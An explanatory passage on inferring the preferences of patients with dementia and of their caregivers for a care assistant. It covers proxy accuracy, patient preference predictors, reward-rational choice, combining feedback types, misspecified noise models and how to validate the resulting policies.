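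Refusals are also not independent of one another. *Social Learning in Lung Transplant Decision* (2024) found that centres were less likely to give final acceptance to lungs offered further down the waiting list, even after accounting for what was known about the donor and the patient. Lungs reach the tenth patient only if the centres of the first nine have refused them, and later centres seem to take those refusals as a sign of poor quality. Ten refusals may therefore reflect little more than the judgement of the first two or three centres.

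According to the National Kidney Foundation's *NKF Applauds HHS Proposed Changes To Improve Transplant Transparency*, a rule proposed in December 2025 would require hospitals in the IOTA Model to regularly tell patients who have been on the waiting list for three years about the offers declined for them. Patients could then object to particular refusals. Their objections would be critiques of the centre's policy, and much better evidence of what they want than the refusals themselves.

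### Patients who decide for themselves

People with a long illness repeatedly decide, without a doctor present, whether to take their medicine. *Why medical innovation is valuable* (Papageorge, 2016) applies dynamic discrete choice methods to such decisions by men with HIV. In its model, patients choose treatment and work jointly, considering how each choice will affect their health, their side effects and the work experience on which later earnings depend.

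Patients in poor health take effective drugs despite harsh side effects. As they recover, they switch to milder, less effective drugs or stop altogether, partly because the side effects make it hard to work. The model explains this pattern without any change in their preferences. An observer who recorded only whether they took the drug would think they had stopped caring about their health.

Hamilton, Hincapie and colleagues, in *Medical Innovation and Health Disparities*, extended this work to men with different levels of education. They studied HAART, the drug combination that transformed HIV treatment in the 1990s but at first had severe side effects. Men with less education were more likely to avoid the side effects that interfered with work, and they gained less from the new treatment over their lives.

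A made-up example shows how easily an observer could misread this. For one man, the drug's health benefit is worth 30 points, and its side effects take away 10. He does physical work, and the pay he would lose takes away another 25. Taking the drug would leave him 5 points worse off, so he declines. An observer who knows nothing about his job will conclude that he minds the side effects at least three times as much as he does, or that he puts little value on his health. With full sick pay, he would be 20 points better off on the drug and would take it.

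Papageorge and his colleagues used the fitted model to simulate two policies. Making everyone take HAART improved health but increased inequality, because men with less education then worked less. Giving people an income that did not depend on work led more men with less education to take HAART, and their health improved. These simulated results depend on the model having separated a dislike of side effects from a need for wages. The researchers could attempt this separation only because the data covered employment as well as treatment.

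Cost and access cause the same difficulty in other illnesses. A patient who skips doses may be unable to pay for them, and one who misses appointments may be unable to get to the clinic. As with the caregiver who had nobody to hand over to, the analyst needs to know what options the person had. Illness can also change what a person prefers. A man who stops his tablets during a severe depression may not endorse that choice when he recovers.

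### How well relatives predict

When patients can't answer, doctors generally ask a relative what the patient would have wanted. Researchers test such proxies by asking patients who can still answer which treatments they would want in imagined illnesses, and asking their relatives to predict the replies. *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) combined 16 such studies, covering 2,595 pairs of patients and proxies. The proxies were right 68% of the time. They did no better when the patient had chosen them for the role or had talked to them about treatment beforehand.

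The second result is surprising, but an experiment is consistent with it. In *Advance Directives as Acts of Communication*, Ditto and colleagues (2001) had some older patients write down their wishes about life-sustaining treatment, and had some of those patients discuss the document with their proxy. Neither step made the proxies' predictions of the patients' wishes more accurate.

One reason is that proxies partly project their own wishes onto patients. *Projection in Surrogate Decisions About Life-Sustaining Medical Treatments* (Fagerlin et al., 2001) found that proxies' predictions were closer to their own wishes than to the patients'.

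A relative's answer that is right 68% of the time is still useful if designers treat it as uncertain. Suppose that every h from 0 to 100 was equally likely beforehand, that c is 4, and that the person's daughter answers no to "Is h at least 50?" If the designers take her answer as fact, h averages 25 and "Hand over early" is practically tied with "Wait first", at 58.5 to 58. If they give her answer a 68% chance of being right, h averages 41 and "Hand over early" leads by 66.5 to 58. However, the 68% figure comes from questions about life-sustaining treatment, and relatives may be better or worse at predicting how someone feels about help at the sink.

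Asking more relatives helps less than it seems to, because relatives can make the same mistake. A brother and sister who grew up together may both dread being washed by somebody else and assume their father does too. If two children were each right 68% of the time and their errors were independent, their agreement would raise the probability that they were right to 82%. Shared errors make the increase smaller. Designers can look for this problem by asking each child what their father would want and what they would want in his place. If the two answers are always the same, the child may mostly be reporting their own preferences.

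Researchers can often ask both the person with dementia and a relative about the present. The Quality of Life in Alzheimer's Disease scale, which Logsdon and colleagues published in 1999, has a version for each. Relatives usually give lower ratings than the people themselves, and the gap tends to be wider when the relative is depressed or worn out. This may be partly because people with dementia are unaware of their difficulties, and partly because relatives rate how the illness looks to them or how their own week has been.

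A person can be the best authority on some questions and a poor one on others. Someone who forgets that yesterday's wash was never finished can't report how often that happens, but can show or say that a voice is irritating right now. Designers would be wrong to discard a person's reactions in the moment because their recall is unreliable.

### When the caregiver also has something at stake

A wife who looks after her husband wants him to be comfortable but also wants to rest, and both wishes influence whether she steps in at the sink. Suppose she knows that a handover is worth 60 points to him, but each one takes away 60 points' worth of her rest, which she weights by λ relative to his interests. She will then act as if a handover were worth 60 − 60λ. If λ is 0.6, the designers will infer h = 24 from her behaviour.

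They would infer the same 24 if she had no interest in resting and he disliked handovers. More recordings of her won't separate the two explanations, but a change in her circumstances might. On days when a paid helper takes the handovers, her rest is no longer at stake, so her decisions about when to call the helper should reflect his interests alone. The designers could also ask her what she would do if her own time didn't matter.

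Once they have separate estimates, they still have to decide how to use them. The table adds the hypothetical fourth policy from earlier, here called "Hand over later", which averages two prompts and ends in unaided completion 60% of the time and a handover 40% of the time.

| Policy | Value to the person | Loss to the caregiver | Total, λ = 0.5 | Total, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt often | 56 | 0 | 56 | 56 |
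| Wait first | 58 | 0 | 58 | 58 |
| Hand over early | 76 | 30 | 61 | 46 |
| Hand over later | 76 | 24 | 64 | 52 |

The designers can keep *separate weights* and show the family the first two columns of numbers. Those columns are enough to rule out "Hand over early" without trading off the husband's interests against his wife's, because "Hand over later" is just as good for him and interrupts her less. A single blended score would have hidden that reason.

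They can *state a trade-off* by choosing λ openly. "Hand over later" is best if λ is below 0.75, and "Wait first" is best if it is above. λ can't be determined from the data, because a standard gamble sets each person's scale separately and doesn't show how many points of her rest equal one point of his comfort. Somebody has to judge that, and stating λ at least lets others challenge the judgement.

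Or they can give *priority to the patient*, and consider the caregiver only when policies are equally good for him. That again leads to "Hand over later". This priority needs a limit, because she can't answer calls all day. If she can manage a handover in at most 30% of sessions, only the first two policies remain, and the better one leaves him 18 points worse off. The family might then do better to find a helper than to argue about weights. Her rest also matters to him, since an exhausted caregiver may have to give up caring at home. The model of what happens next should include that effect, whatever λ is.

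Some systems use a simulated negotiation to balance the doctor's preferences against the patient's. *Participatory-informed preference optimization (PiPrO)* (2026) describes methods in which one program represents the doctor and another the patient. Each has its own weights for cost, effectiveness and side effects, and they exchange offers until they agree, conceding more as time passes. The two sets of preferences start out separate, but the agreement depends on how quickly each program concedes. A designer who makes the patient's program concede faster therefore favours the doctor without stating a trade-off.

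### Predicting for people who cannot be asked

If relatives are right only about two-thirds of the time, a statistical prediction might do as well. In *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (2007), Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler tested the simple rule that patients want treatment if it gives them at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate again. The rule uses no information about the individual, yet it predicted patients' answers about as accurately as their relatives did.

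Rid and Wendler (2014) proposed a *patient preference predictor*, which would use a survey of many people's treatment preferences to estimate an incapacitated patient's wishes from characteristics such as age, sex and religion. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp and colleagues, 2024) proposes a version based on a language model, which would be further trained on the patient's emails, social media posts, earlier treatment decisions and similar material so that it could answer as the patient might have. Earp and colleagues argue for building such a system but do not measure how accurate it would be.

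A predictor's accuracy would be difficult to measure properly. Researchers can compare its predictions with the answers of people who can still give them, but those people are imagining an illness they don't have. A predictor can also score well by learning what most people want. If 80% of patients refuse a treatment, always predicting refusal is right 80% of the time but wrong about every patient who would have accepted. The useful test is whether the predictor can identify those patients better than a relative who knows them.

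Proponents argue that the aim of asking relatives is to give patients the treatment they would have chosen, so a more accurate method serves that aim better. It could also relieve relatives, many of whom find these decisions distressing. Rid and Wendler want to keep the family involved, and relatives could use the prediction as one piece of information.

Sharadin (2018), in *Patient Preference Predictors and the Problem of Naked Statistical Evidence*, objects to deciding for a person from facts about groups. Courts are reluctant to find someone liable merely because most similar people are, even when that person probably is too. A doctor who withholds treatment because 80% of women of a patient's age would refuse it seems to make a similar mistake. A predictor trained on the patient's own words is less open to this objection because it uses evidence about her. But it still fills gaps with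 patterns from other people's writing, and neither the family nor the doctor can easily tell which parts of an answer come from her words and which from theirs.

Another objection is about consent. Mainz (2023), in *The Patient Preference Predictor and the Objection from Higher-Order Preferences*, considers people who care how others reach the decision as well as what they decide. A patient might want her daughter to choose for her, even if an algorithm would more often identify the treatment she prefers. Overruling the daughter would then go against the patient's wishes even when the algorithm is right about the treatment. A predictor could try to estimate this wish too, but relying on that estimate already assumes that the patient accepts being predicted.

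Asking in advance avoids this circularity. A person in the early stages of dementia can often still say whether a program may study her messages, what decisions it may inform and who should make the final decision. Permission to film someone at the sink so that the assistant can time its prompts does not obviously cover using the films to infer whether she would want a feeding tube. Her emails also contain the words of other people, who have not agreed to have them studied.

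When nobody asked a person about their preferences in time, the consequences of a wrong inference matter. If an assistant wrongly infers that a resident prefers a woman's voice, she can frown or turn away, and staff can change the voice the same day. If it wrongly infers that she would refuse antibiotics, there may be no chance to correct the mistake.

Even with an accurate predictor, someone would have to decide whether it should predict the person's past or present preferences. Philosophers have long disagreed about this choice for patients whose wishes change with dementia. Ronald Dworkin, in *Life's Dominion* (1993), held that the values someone formed while competent should govern her later care. Rebecca Dresser replied that this can sacrifice the interests of the person she is now. A language model trained on decades of a patient's letters predicts her earlier values, so relying on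 it follows Dworkin's view. Suppose a woman's letters show that she was fiercely independent and imply an h of 10, but she now relaxes at the sink whenever her daughter comes in, which implies an h of 60. Both estimates may be correct, but the assistant can follow only one.

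## Combining the evidence, choosing a method and checking the result

Designers who interview a patient, film a caregiver and collect critiques will have several estimates of h and c, which will seldom agree exactly. Relying on one estimate wastes the other evidence. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) offers a way to use all the evidence at once.

### Every piece of evidence as a choice

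Jeon and colleagues treat each answer, action, comparison or correction as a choice from a set of options. To interpret a choice, designers have to specify the options and the course of events each one stands for. When a critic says "It should have waited," the options are prompting and waiting. Someone who answers "Is h at least 50?" is choosing between a certain handover and a coin toss. If a caregiver switches the assistant off, the options are the session as the assistant would have continued it and a session in which it stays silent from then on.

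Softmax choice then gives the probability of each choice under a reward function r, based on the value of the events that each option stands for. Each source of evidence can have its own noise scale σ. If the errors in different choices are independent, their probabilities multiply:

P(r | evidence) ∝ P(r) × P(choice 1 | r) × P(choice 2 | r) × …

In the running example, suppose that c is 4 and that h is either 20 or 60, with equal probability at first. The designers collect three pieces of evidence:

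- The person answers yes to "Is h at least 50?" If people answer such questions correctly nine times in ten, a yes is 9 times as likely when h is 60.
- The person prefers a summary of "Hand over early" to a summary of "Wait first". With a noise scale of 10, they would do so 86% of the time if h were 60 and 45% if it were 20, a ratio of 1.9.
- A caregiver with the same preferences waits first in one session. As calculated earlier, with a noise scale of 5 this gives a ratio of 16 in the other direction.

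The first two ratios multiply to 17, and the third almost cancels them. The probability that h is 60 ends up at 51%.

The noise scales determined how much an interview counted relative to a recording, so the designers didn't have to choose that weight separately. They did have to assume what the noise scales were, which options the caregiver had, and that the caregiver and the person shared one reward function. They also assumed that errors were independent. But someone who overvalues certainty will make the same mistake in ten gambles, and multiplying the likelihoods of the ten answers would count that mistake ten times. Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot with a wrong model of people may infer a worse reward function than a designer could write by hand.

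A hand-written reward function can serve as evidence if designers trust it only in the situations they had in mind when they wrote it. COACH's designers, for example, chose a reward of −1000 for calling the caregiver for a trial in which they wanted no calls. Jeon and colleagues use the example of a robot arm that has to move efficiently while keeping suitable distances from a person and a table. A hand-written reward function worked in two settings, but many other reward functions that fitted this evidence equally well produced bad movements in two new settings. After the researchers added one improved movement and one comparison, every remaining candidate produced the right movement in all four settings. They generated this feedback from a reward function they already knew.

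The way someone chooses to respond can also be informative. For example, a caregiver who switches the assistant off when they could have corrected it probably thought a correction would not be enough.

Designers can also use the combined probabilities to decide what to ask next. Jeon and colleagues suggest asking the question expected to most reduce uncertainty about the reward, allowing for the time it takes. In their simulated navigation tasks, this meant asking for demonstrations first and comparisons later. For a care assistant, the expected improvement in the policy is a better guide, because learning more about the reward doesn't always change the decision.

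### Experiments with mixed evidence

Adding one demonstration to a series of comparisons gives the clearest reduction in the number of comparisons needed. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) tested this with simulated users. One demonstration and 10 comparisons taught a program as much as 30 comparisons alone in a driving task, 35 in a landing task and 20 in a task with a robot arm. Using three demonstrations instead of one slowed learning with the robot arm, which is hard to steer, because the demonstrations were of lower quality.

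Fifteen people then trained a real robot arm to reach a goal, keep low and avoid an obstacle. Each person used two methods, one with five demonstrations and a mixed one with one demonstration and 15 comparisons. They preferred the mixed method and thought its robot did the task better. Many had struggled to steer the arm, and the robots that learned only from demonstrations often put too much weight on avoiding the obstacle. In a new layout with the obstacle closer, some of these robots didn't try to reach the goal. However, participants did not find the mixed method easier to use, partly because each comparison took about 45 seconds to generate.

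In *MAVRL*, Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026) combined four kinds of evidence: demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and the moments when a supervisor stops the program. Policies learned from all four scored between 93.5 and 100 in six simulated tasks, on a scale where 0 is the score of a random policy and 100 is roughly the score of one trained on the true rewards.

The four kinds of evidence had different weaknesses. Demonstrations gave precise rewards along the demonstrated path but almost no information elsewhere. Comparisons gave information about more states but sometimes assigned high rewards to states that the program often passed through, even if they weren't the best ones. Ratings identified the goal but little around it, and stops showed mainly what to avoid.

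Fitting one reward function to all the sources together can work better than fitting one to each source and averaging the results. In one task tested by Baur and colleagues, the joint fit scored 100 and averaging scored 55. Separately fitted rewards can have different scales, and averaging them mixes those scales.

Part of the benefit of mixing kinds of evidence came from having more evidence. When Baur and colleagues kept the total amount fixed, mixtures still did at least as well as the best single kind in the tasks with continuous movement, but in the grid tasks a single informative kind often did better.

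No mixture works best everywhere, either. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (Brown, Ek and Mullins, 2025) fitted comparisons and ranked demonstrations together, including demonstrations of what not to do. This beat the common practice of learning from demonstrations first and then adjusting the result with comparisons. But good demonstrations alone did best in two of the four tasks, demonstrations with comparisons in one, and a mixture of everything in the last. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) compared six kinds of feedback in ten environments and also found that the best kind varied. In all three of these studies, programs gave the feedback, and their errors are more regular than a tired caregiver's.

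### When the noise level is wrong

A wrong noise scale may do no harm when there is only one source, since it only rescales the rewards, as *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. But when there are several sources, the noise scales determine how much weight each source gets. In the example above, the caregiver's single decision to wait favours h = 20 by a factor of 3 if σ is 10, by 16 if σ is 5, and by about 4,700 if σ is 2.

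*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) found that assuming too little noise in people's behaviour is worse than assuming too much. A program that assumes people make almost no mistakes can reject the true reward function because of a single mistake, while one that assumes too many learns more cautiously but can still find it.

They recommend measuring the noise separately for each kind of feedback, by asking people to respond as if they had a reward function that the researchers already know. Seven people did this for five reward functions, giving five demonstrations and five comparisons for each. Slippery controls made the demonstrations difficult, and measuring the noise improved what the program learned from them. Measuring it made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. A care team could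 similarly describe an imaginary resident who hates handovers but doesn't mind prompts, and ask caregivers to choose between films on that resident's behalf.

Ghosal and colleagues also qualify the advice to start with demonstrations. In their simulations, demonstrations were more informative than comparisons only when people made few mistakes. Someone acting almost at random can do many uninformative things, but a comparison limits them to two options the designers picked.

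Measuring the noise doesn't fix a response model of the wrong type. According to *Human irrationality* (2021), assuming the wrong type of irrationality impairs learning far more than the irrationality itself does. In one example, a person heads for a small reward nearby because they don't look far enough ahead to notice a larger one. A program that assumes softmax choice infers that the larger reward can't be much better. Softmax choice is also a demanding assumption, since, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues note, a perfect softmax chooser would have to know the exact value of every action.

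Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that an arbitrarily small error in the response model can cause a very large error in the inferred reward. Their proof changes the person's behaviour at exactly the actions in the data, which is unlikely to happen by chance. They also show that the expected squared error in the reward is at most proportional to the average error in the response model if a further condition holds. Roughly, if raising a reward makes an action less attractive, raising it further must never make that action attractive again. In tests with simulated biases and with demonstrations from ten people playing a landing game, better response models led to better reward estimates.

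Having several sources can also limit the damage. Baur and colleagues made one kind of feedback at a time noisier or less well calibrated than their program assumed. When they altered comparisons, ratings or stops, the program using all four kinds kept at least 90% of its performance, whereas programs using a single kind sometimes kept only 10%. When they altered demonstrations, the program using all four kinds kept 38% to 50%. If the same is true in care, the response model for recorded behaviour, the most plentiful evidence, needs the most scrutiny.

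### The four methods side by side

| | Direct elicitation | Observed behaviour | Comparisons | Critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the person must be able to do | Imagine outcomes and weigh risks | Choose freely and foresee the results | Keep both options in mind | Spot a bad step and name a better one |
| What designers must know about the environment | Nothing to interpret an answer; event counts to choose a policy | Transition probabilities and the options available each time | Event counts, or what the person expects of each option | What each alternative action would lead to |
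| Usual response model | Expected utility, perhaps with occasional errors | Softmax choice among actions | Bradley–Terry | The suggested action is at least as good as the one shown |
| What stays undetermined | Outcomes nobody asked about | Potentials, the scale, and outcomes that were never at stake | Strength of preference, unless the trade-offs or noise are known | Weights that none of the situations shown depend on |
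| Typical burden | A dozen questions to several hours of interviews | Little effort, but weeks of recording and a loss of privacy | Ten to fifty pairs for a simple device | Several rounds of watching and commenting |
| Characteristic failure | Overvaluing certainty | Mistaking a constraint for a preference | Judging luck or presentation | Mistaking a model error for a preference |

### Choosing a method in four situations

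*A competent patient faces one serious decision.* Someone choosing between two cancer operations has made no similar choices and can't try both, so it makes sense to ask for their utilities directly. The interviewer can start from the utilities of earlier patients, ask only questions that could change the recommendation, and repeat the decisive ones in a different form. The patient should then see the recommended operation beside the closest alternative, with the chances of each outcome, and choose. A patient who rejects the recommendation may care about something the interview left out.

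A person with dementia who uses an aid every day may find questions about gambles too hard, but can still react to a voice or a prompt as it happens. Designers can use short comparisons to settle these details and caregivers' critiques to time prompts and handovers. Relatives can help by answering questions about outcomes the person can no longer describe, as long as designers treat their answers as uncertain.

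Interviews with disabled users also need to suit what each person can do. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026) studied how people with severe physical impairments want a kitchen robot to behave, including how fast it moves, how often it notifies them and how close it comes. Participants watched videos and could respond by speech, text or another accessible method.

The person should also keep some control, even if the assistant predicts their wishes well. *Improving through Interaction* (2026) cites earlier studies in which users of assistive robots valued control over how the robot helped them and felt that full automation reduced it. Giving the person a simple way to stop the prompts would preserve some control and provide evidence about what they prefer.

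*When a device has settings that people can try safely*, comparisons work best, as they did for hearing aids and exoskeletons. Designers should allow the answer "about equal", which reduced wrong answers in the simulations that combined demonstrations with comparisons. They should also choose pairs that people can tell apart. In the same project, real users found questions easier when the program accounted for how uncertain their answers would be. *CRED* (2026), which also varies the surroundings in which people compare a robot's movements, reports that users found its questions easier to judge and less mentally demanding.

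*If a hospital has only records*, designers should not present the inferred rewards as patients' preferences, because the records mostly describe what staff did. Sometimes designers don't need rewards. As Rawat and Rust explain, analysts can predict some effects of a policy directly from past data if policies have varied enough. A hospital that has used two sedation protocols could compare the protocols' results, after allowing for differences between the patients, and ask patients which results matter to them.

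If the hospital does infer rewards, it can keep every reward function that fits the records and calculate each policy's maximum regret, as Regan and Boutilier do with incomplete preferences. It can also use the fitted model to find puzzling decisions to discuss with staff. The model should not be the only reason for a new treatment policy.

### When a gamble and behaviour disagree

Suppose the person's answers to standard gambles imply h = 60, but the caregiver has waited first in every recorded session. With c = 4, waiting first is the best policy only if h is at most 24. Averaging 60 and 24 would give 42, which neither source supports.

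The designers should first check how wrong the gamble answer would have to be to change the decision. "Hand over early" is worth 46 + 0.5h and "Wait first" is worth 58, so handing over early is better whenever h exceeds 24. The gamble answer of 60 could therefore be 36 points too high without changing the choice. That margin is wide even for people who overvalue certainty. Judging by the average answers in Wakker and Deneffe's survival experiment, someone who answers 60 might have a true utility of about 35, which is still well above 24.

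The caregiver's behaviour would change the decision if it reflected a free choice based on the person's preferences. More recordings of the same kind can't show whether it did, so the next step is to find out whether the caregiver could have handed over, by checking the staff rota or asking the caregiver.

Until the designers know, they can include their doubt in the calculation. Suppose they have three recorded sessions and think there is a 50% chance that nobody could take over in any of them. The sessions then favour h = 20 by a factor of only 1.4, compared with more than 4,000 if the designers were certain the caregiver was free. Adding the person's yes to "Is h at least 50?" and their preference for the summary of "Hand over early" brings the probability that h is 60 to about 93%.

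If a colleague turns out to have been free all along, the designers should ask the caregiver why they never handed over. The caregiver may have been protecting colleagues' time, or may expect waiting to work more often than the model predicts. Or they may have noticed that being passed to somebody else frightens the person in their care. In that case, the interviewer should describe the handover more fully and repeat the gamble.

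Shah and Krasheninnikov (2019) describe a similar conflict in *Learning preferences by looking at the world*. Their simulated robot infers what Alice wants from the state of her home. For example, an unbroken vase on her usual route suggests that she has been avoiding it. The inferred reward will sometimes conflict with her instructions, and they suggest that the robot should ideally find those situations and ask her. For their demonstration, they added the inferred reward to the instructed one, with an adjustable weight. They also note that an unbroken vase far from Alice's usual routes is weak evidence, since she was unlikely to break it anyway. Likewise, the absence of handovers is weak evidence if handing over was never a realistic option.

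### Checking the result

Designers should check the result by predicting choices that played no part in the fitting. They should set aside whole days or whole people, because neighbouring moments in a session are too alike to test the predictions properly. They should also compare the predictions with those of a simple rule. In the ventilator study, always predicting "no change" would have been about as accurate as the fitted reward function.

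The most useful choices to set aside for checking the result are those people made under different conditions. Suppose a colleague is free for ten sessions, and the caregiver knows it. If the caregiver acts on h = 60, they should hand over early in about 96% of sessions and wait first in 3%. If they act on h = 20, they should hand over early in 29% and wait first in 43%. Ten such sessions would do more to distinguish these two values of h than a hundred sessions in which nobody could take over.

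*A sensitivity test shows how much the weights can change before the best policy changes.* With c = 4, "Hand over early" is best only if h is above 24. That threshold rises to 30 for c = 3, 40 for c = 2 and 50 for c = 1, so someone with h = 60 has a smaller margin if prompts bother them less than the designers think. The event counts need the same test. With h = 60 and c = 4, "Wait first" would overtake "Hand over early" only if waiting led to completion in more than 88% of sessions instead of 70%. A few weeks of recordings should be enough to rule that out.

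*The third test is to show the policy to the people it affects.* A policy can pass the first two tests and still ignore something that matters to them, such as the temperature of the water. The person, their caregivers and their family should see ordinary sessions as well as those where the new policy differs most from current practice. Using a new setting also helps, since the robot arm that learned to avoid obstacles might have looked fine in the layout where people had trained it. A staff member should be present for the first live sessions and able to stop the assistant.

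*Repeating the checks as people change.* Dementia affects both what a person can do and what they want. When predictions get worse, designers should first use recent recordings to check whether the person still responds to prompts as before. If they do, their preferences may have changed, and older evidence should count for less. Designers can reduce its weight by raising its likelihood ratios to a power below 1. With a power of 0.5, an old answer that favoured h = 60 by a factor of 9 would favour it by a factor of 3.

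The designers don't have to repeat the whole interview each time. As long as c stays near 4, the choice between the two policies depends only on whether h is above 24. An interviewer can test whether it is by asking the person to choose between a 50% chance of a handover and a 12% chance of unaided completion, with no completion otherwise. If the person can no longer weigh such chances, staff can try each policy for a few days and note when the person seems calm and when they pull away.
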